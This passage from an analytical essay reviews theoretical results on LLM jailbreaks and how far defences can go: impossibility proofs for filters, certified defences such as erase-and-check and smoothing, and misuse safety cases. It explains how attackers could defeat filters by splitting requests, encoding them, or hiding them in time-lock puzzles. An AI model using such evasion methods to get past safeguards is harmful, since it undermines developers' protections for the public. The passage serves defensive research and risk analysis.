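*K* measures how far training moved the model from its starting point, *n* is the number of training prompts, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. If the training error and ϱ add up to 0.001 and 1% of the prompts are harmful, the error on harmful prompts is at most 0.1. If the harmful share *h* is only 0.05%, the bound is 2, which rules out nothing. A model that has learned its data well must therefore imitate the harmful part well too, unless that part is very small. This exception fits the results of O'Brien and colleagues, whose models knew little about dangerous biology after training on filtered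 data.

The second result has the title "Jailbreak is unavoidable". It concerns an attacker who keeps the harmful concept and varies the query, and who succeeds with a probability of at least

1 − *g* × (1 − *F*)

*F* approaches 1 as the attacker becomes able to shift the model's probabilities further, or as possible harmful answers outnumber safe ones by more. The factor *g* measures how heavily safety training has concentrated models in the region the attacker can't reach, compared with an even spread. If *F* is 0.98 and *g* is 1, the attacker succeeds at least 98% of the time. With the same *F* and a *g* of 50, that guaranteed minimum falls to zero. The purpose of safety training is to concentrate models in a safe region, so the formula supports a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title.

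The framework also assumes that the concept alone determines which answers are possible, that the attacker can shift the output by a given amount, and that safety training only suppresses harmful answers, leaving them within the model's range. Su and colleagues blame the survival of these answers on the term in preference training that penalises drift from the original model, which Lee and colleagues also suspected of leaving GPT-2's toxic units in place. When Su and colleagues changed that term for harmful prompts, average attack success fell from 42% to 37% on one set of requests and from 28% to 21% on another. This gives their explanation some support, but most of the attacks that had worked before probably still did.

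### What a filter cannot guarantee

A filter leaves α unchanged and tries to stop the harmful answer from reaching the user. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that no filter that judges one exchange at a time can guarantee this, because harmless parts can add up to a harmful whole. They compare this to a loophole in Isaac Asimov's robot stories, where robots that may not harm people together poison somebody by each carrying out one innocent-looking step. A filter that sees the steps in separate conversations would find nothing to block in any of them.

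To split a request, a user has to know the parts and how they fit together. In the extreme case, a model allowed to output only single letters could spell out any secret, but only for a user who already knew it. The weakness is therefore more useful to an expert who wants to save time than to a novice who doesn't know what to ask for. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating this as a computer security problem, by controlling who has access and monitoring what users do, instead of waiting for a better classifier.

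They also prove that if the user might have a private code, a filter that checks only outputs must allow everything or nothing, because any innocent sentence could encode a harmful one. Filtering inputs as well solves only part of this problem. For inputs that contain programs, a classic theorem of computer science rules out any general method of deciding what every program will do. The theorem assumes computers with unlimited memory, but the long struggle to detect malware suggests that the problem is hard on real computers too.

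Cryptography places another limit on input filters. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can catch every harmful prompt. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are messages that are quick to seal but take a long, predictable computation to open. In the standard design, each step of that computation needs the result of the one before, so using more computers doesn't help. Suppose a model can spend 1,000 steps on a prompt and its filter can spend 50. If a request takes 500 steps to open, the model can read it, but the filter can't distinguish it from an innocent one. The assumption that the filter does much less computation than the model is realistic, because developers want filters like that.

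Cryptographers believe that the puzzles the theorem relies on exist but have not proved it, and the theorem covers only some models. The model in the proof solves the puzzle and then follows the instructions inside, which Ball and colleagues admit is contrived. They reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked contrived until somebody exploited them, as in a 2016 theft of over $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum network. The theorem also assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internals. It therefore doesn't rule out a monitor that reads the model's activations, which could use the work the model has already done to solve the puzzle.

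Another theorem covers output filters, including those that use more computation than the model. It applies where harm is hard to recognise from the text. One of the paper's examples is a complicated business plan that saves money by quietly excluding certain customers. Weapon recipes are easier to filter, as long as they are in plain language.

### What certified defences guarantee

Some defences come with a proof, but only for small changes to a prompt. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) describes a method called erase-and-check. It deletes up to *d* words from the prompt in every permitted way, runs a safety filter on each shortened version, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If an attacker hides a harmful request by adding up to *d* words, one of the shortened versions is the original request. So if the filter flags the original, erase-and-check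 blocks the disguised version too. The proof works for any filter and doesn't depend on understanding the model.

The guarantee requires more computation as *d* grows. If the attacker can add words only at the end, the filter has to run *d* + 1 times. If the added words could be anywhere in a 30-word prompt, it has to run 4,526 times to cover three added words and 768,212 times to cover six. Each run could also raise a false alarm, so the method becomes less accurate on safe prompts as *d* increases.

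A newer method, in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026), relies on random samples. In simplified form, it keeps *k* of a prompt's *N* words at random, classifies what is left, repeats this many times and takes a vote. If an attacker edits *r* words, the share of samples that contain none of them is

C(*N* − *r*, *k*) ÷ C(*N*, *k*)

where C(*N*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* words from *N*. For a 100-word prompt with five edited words, 58% of the samples avoid the edits if each keeps 10 words, but only 3% do if each keeps 50. Small samples therefore give a stronger guarantee, but they make it harder to tell what the prompt is about. Even with 10-word samples, the edits could change 42% of the votes. The result is safe only if about 92% of the votes were right to begin with, which is a lot to ask of a classifier that sees ten random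 words in a hundred.

A bound of five words is much smaller than the changes people make to prompts. An ordinary paraphrase can change most of the words, and a translation changes nearly all of them, so neither is within the bound. A certificate with this bound would not have covered the rewordings that got past the theatre's first patch.

SmoothLLM, a related defence, changes random characters in several copies of the prompt and follows the majority of the results. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) develops it for jailbreaks in which software searches for a string of text to add to the request. The certificate assumes that changing enough characters in the string always disables the attack. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) replaces "always" with a probability of at least 1 − ε, because some attacks survive the changes. But the developer must estimate ε from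 known attacks, so the guarantee extends only to similar ones. A jailbreak written in ordinary sentences would probably still work with a few characters changed.

### Existence and cost

A proof that a jailbreak exists leaves open how hard it would be to find. Similarly, every bank password is on the list of possible passwords, but accounts are safe because the list is too long to search. The attacker in Ball and colleagues' paper has an easy task, but only if the model cooperates, while the attacker in Glukhov and colleagues' paper needs expertise. Su and colleagues assume that an attacker can shift the model's output far enough, but don't derive how much work that takes.

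Wolf and colleagues' result is the most worrying of these because it shows how to construct the prompt, and the prompt is short. They suggest that limiting prompt length could in theory protect a well-aligned model. But in the two-clerk example, the limit would have to be below seven sentences before the patch and below 14 after it, which is too short for many ordinary uses. However, the researchers took their prompts from a copy of the model that already misbehaved, and an attacker with such a copy would have little reason to jailbreak the original. An attacker might be able to use a weaker model instead, but the researchers tested attitudes such as disagreeableness, not dangerous knowledge.

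Developers can still make jailbreaks harder despite these results, which is the aim of the constant patching that Vassilev recommends. But nobody can yet calculate the minimum effort a jailbreak would take, the way a bank can calculate how many guesses a random password would take. Researchers can only measure the effort an attack takes with the methods people have tried.

### Arguing from effort and response time

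A developer can still use those measurements as evidence in a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, which engineers call a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes safety cases based on a model's inability to do serious harm from those based on safeguards. The first kind no longer holds once the model becomes capable of serious harm.

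*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through the second kind for an imaginary developer. The example concerns novices with less than $30,000 who would need more than two weeks to cause large-scale harm.

1. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests.
2. A paid red team tries to get them answered, and the developer records how much time each further answer takes.
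3. A second team measures how long it takes to get around account bans, and the developer adds that time.
4. Experts estimate how many people would attempt the harm, how long they would persist and how likely they would be to succeed.
5. The developer compares the resulting risk with the risk if the model were not available.

The yearly risk is

risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the average damage from a success, *f*(*t*) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*. Safeguards lower the risk by delaying success. Suppose a harmful project takes 30 days with an unguarded model, and getting around the safeguards adds 90. If 20% of attackers would persist for 30 days but only 2% for 120, the safeguards prevent nine out of ten completed projects, even though every request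 eventually gets through.

The argument also depends on how quickly the developer reacts. The developer keeps testing after release and commits to strengthening the safeguards or restricting access within a month if the estimated risk approaches a set limit. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that made all the safeguards useless at once. With their example settings, the risk took three months to reach the limit because attackers still had to do the rest of the work, so a response within a month was quick enough. Anthropic's patch for Fable 5 would have met the one-month deadline.

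Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the delay helps much less against harms that need only a few answers or a few days. Finding a flaw in a company's software could be one of them. They also describe the numbers in their model as highly uncertain, and some of the simplifications are optimistic. For example, the simulation assumes that a newly released jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers, which seems unlikely if the jailbreak is in the news.

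Most importantly, the developer has to learn of the jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues' imaginary developer pays for reports of jailbreaks, searches for them online and buys them on black markets. If an attacker finds one first and keeps it secret, the three months begin before the developer's one month.
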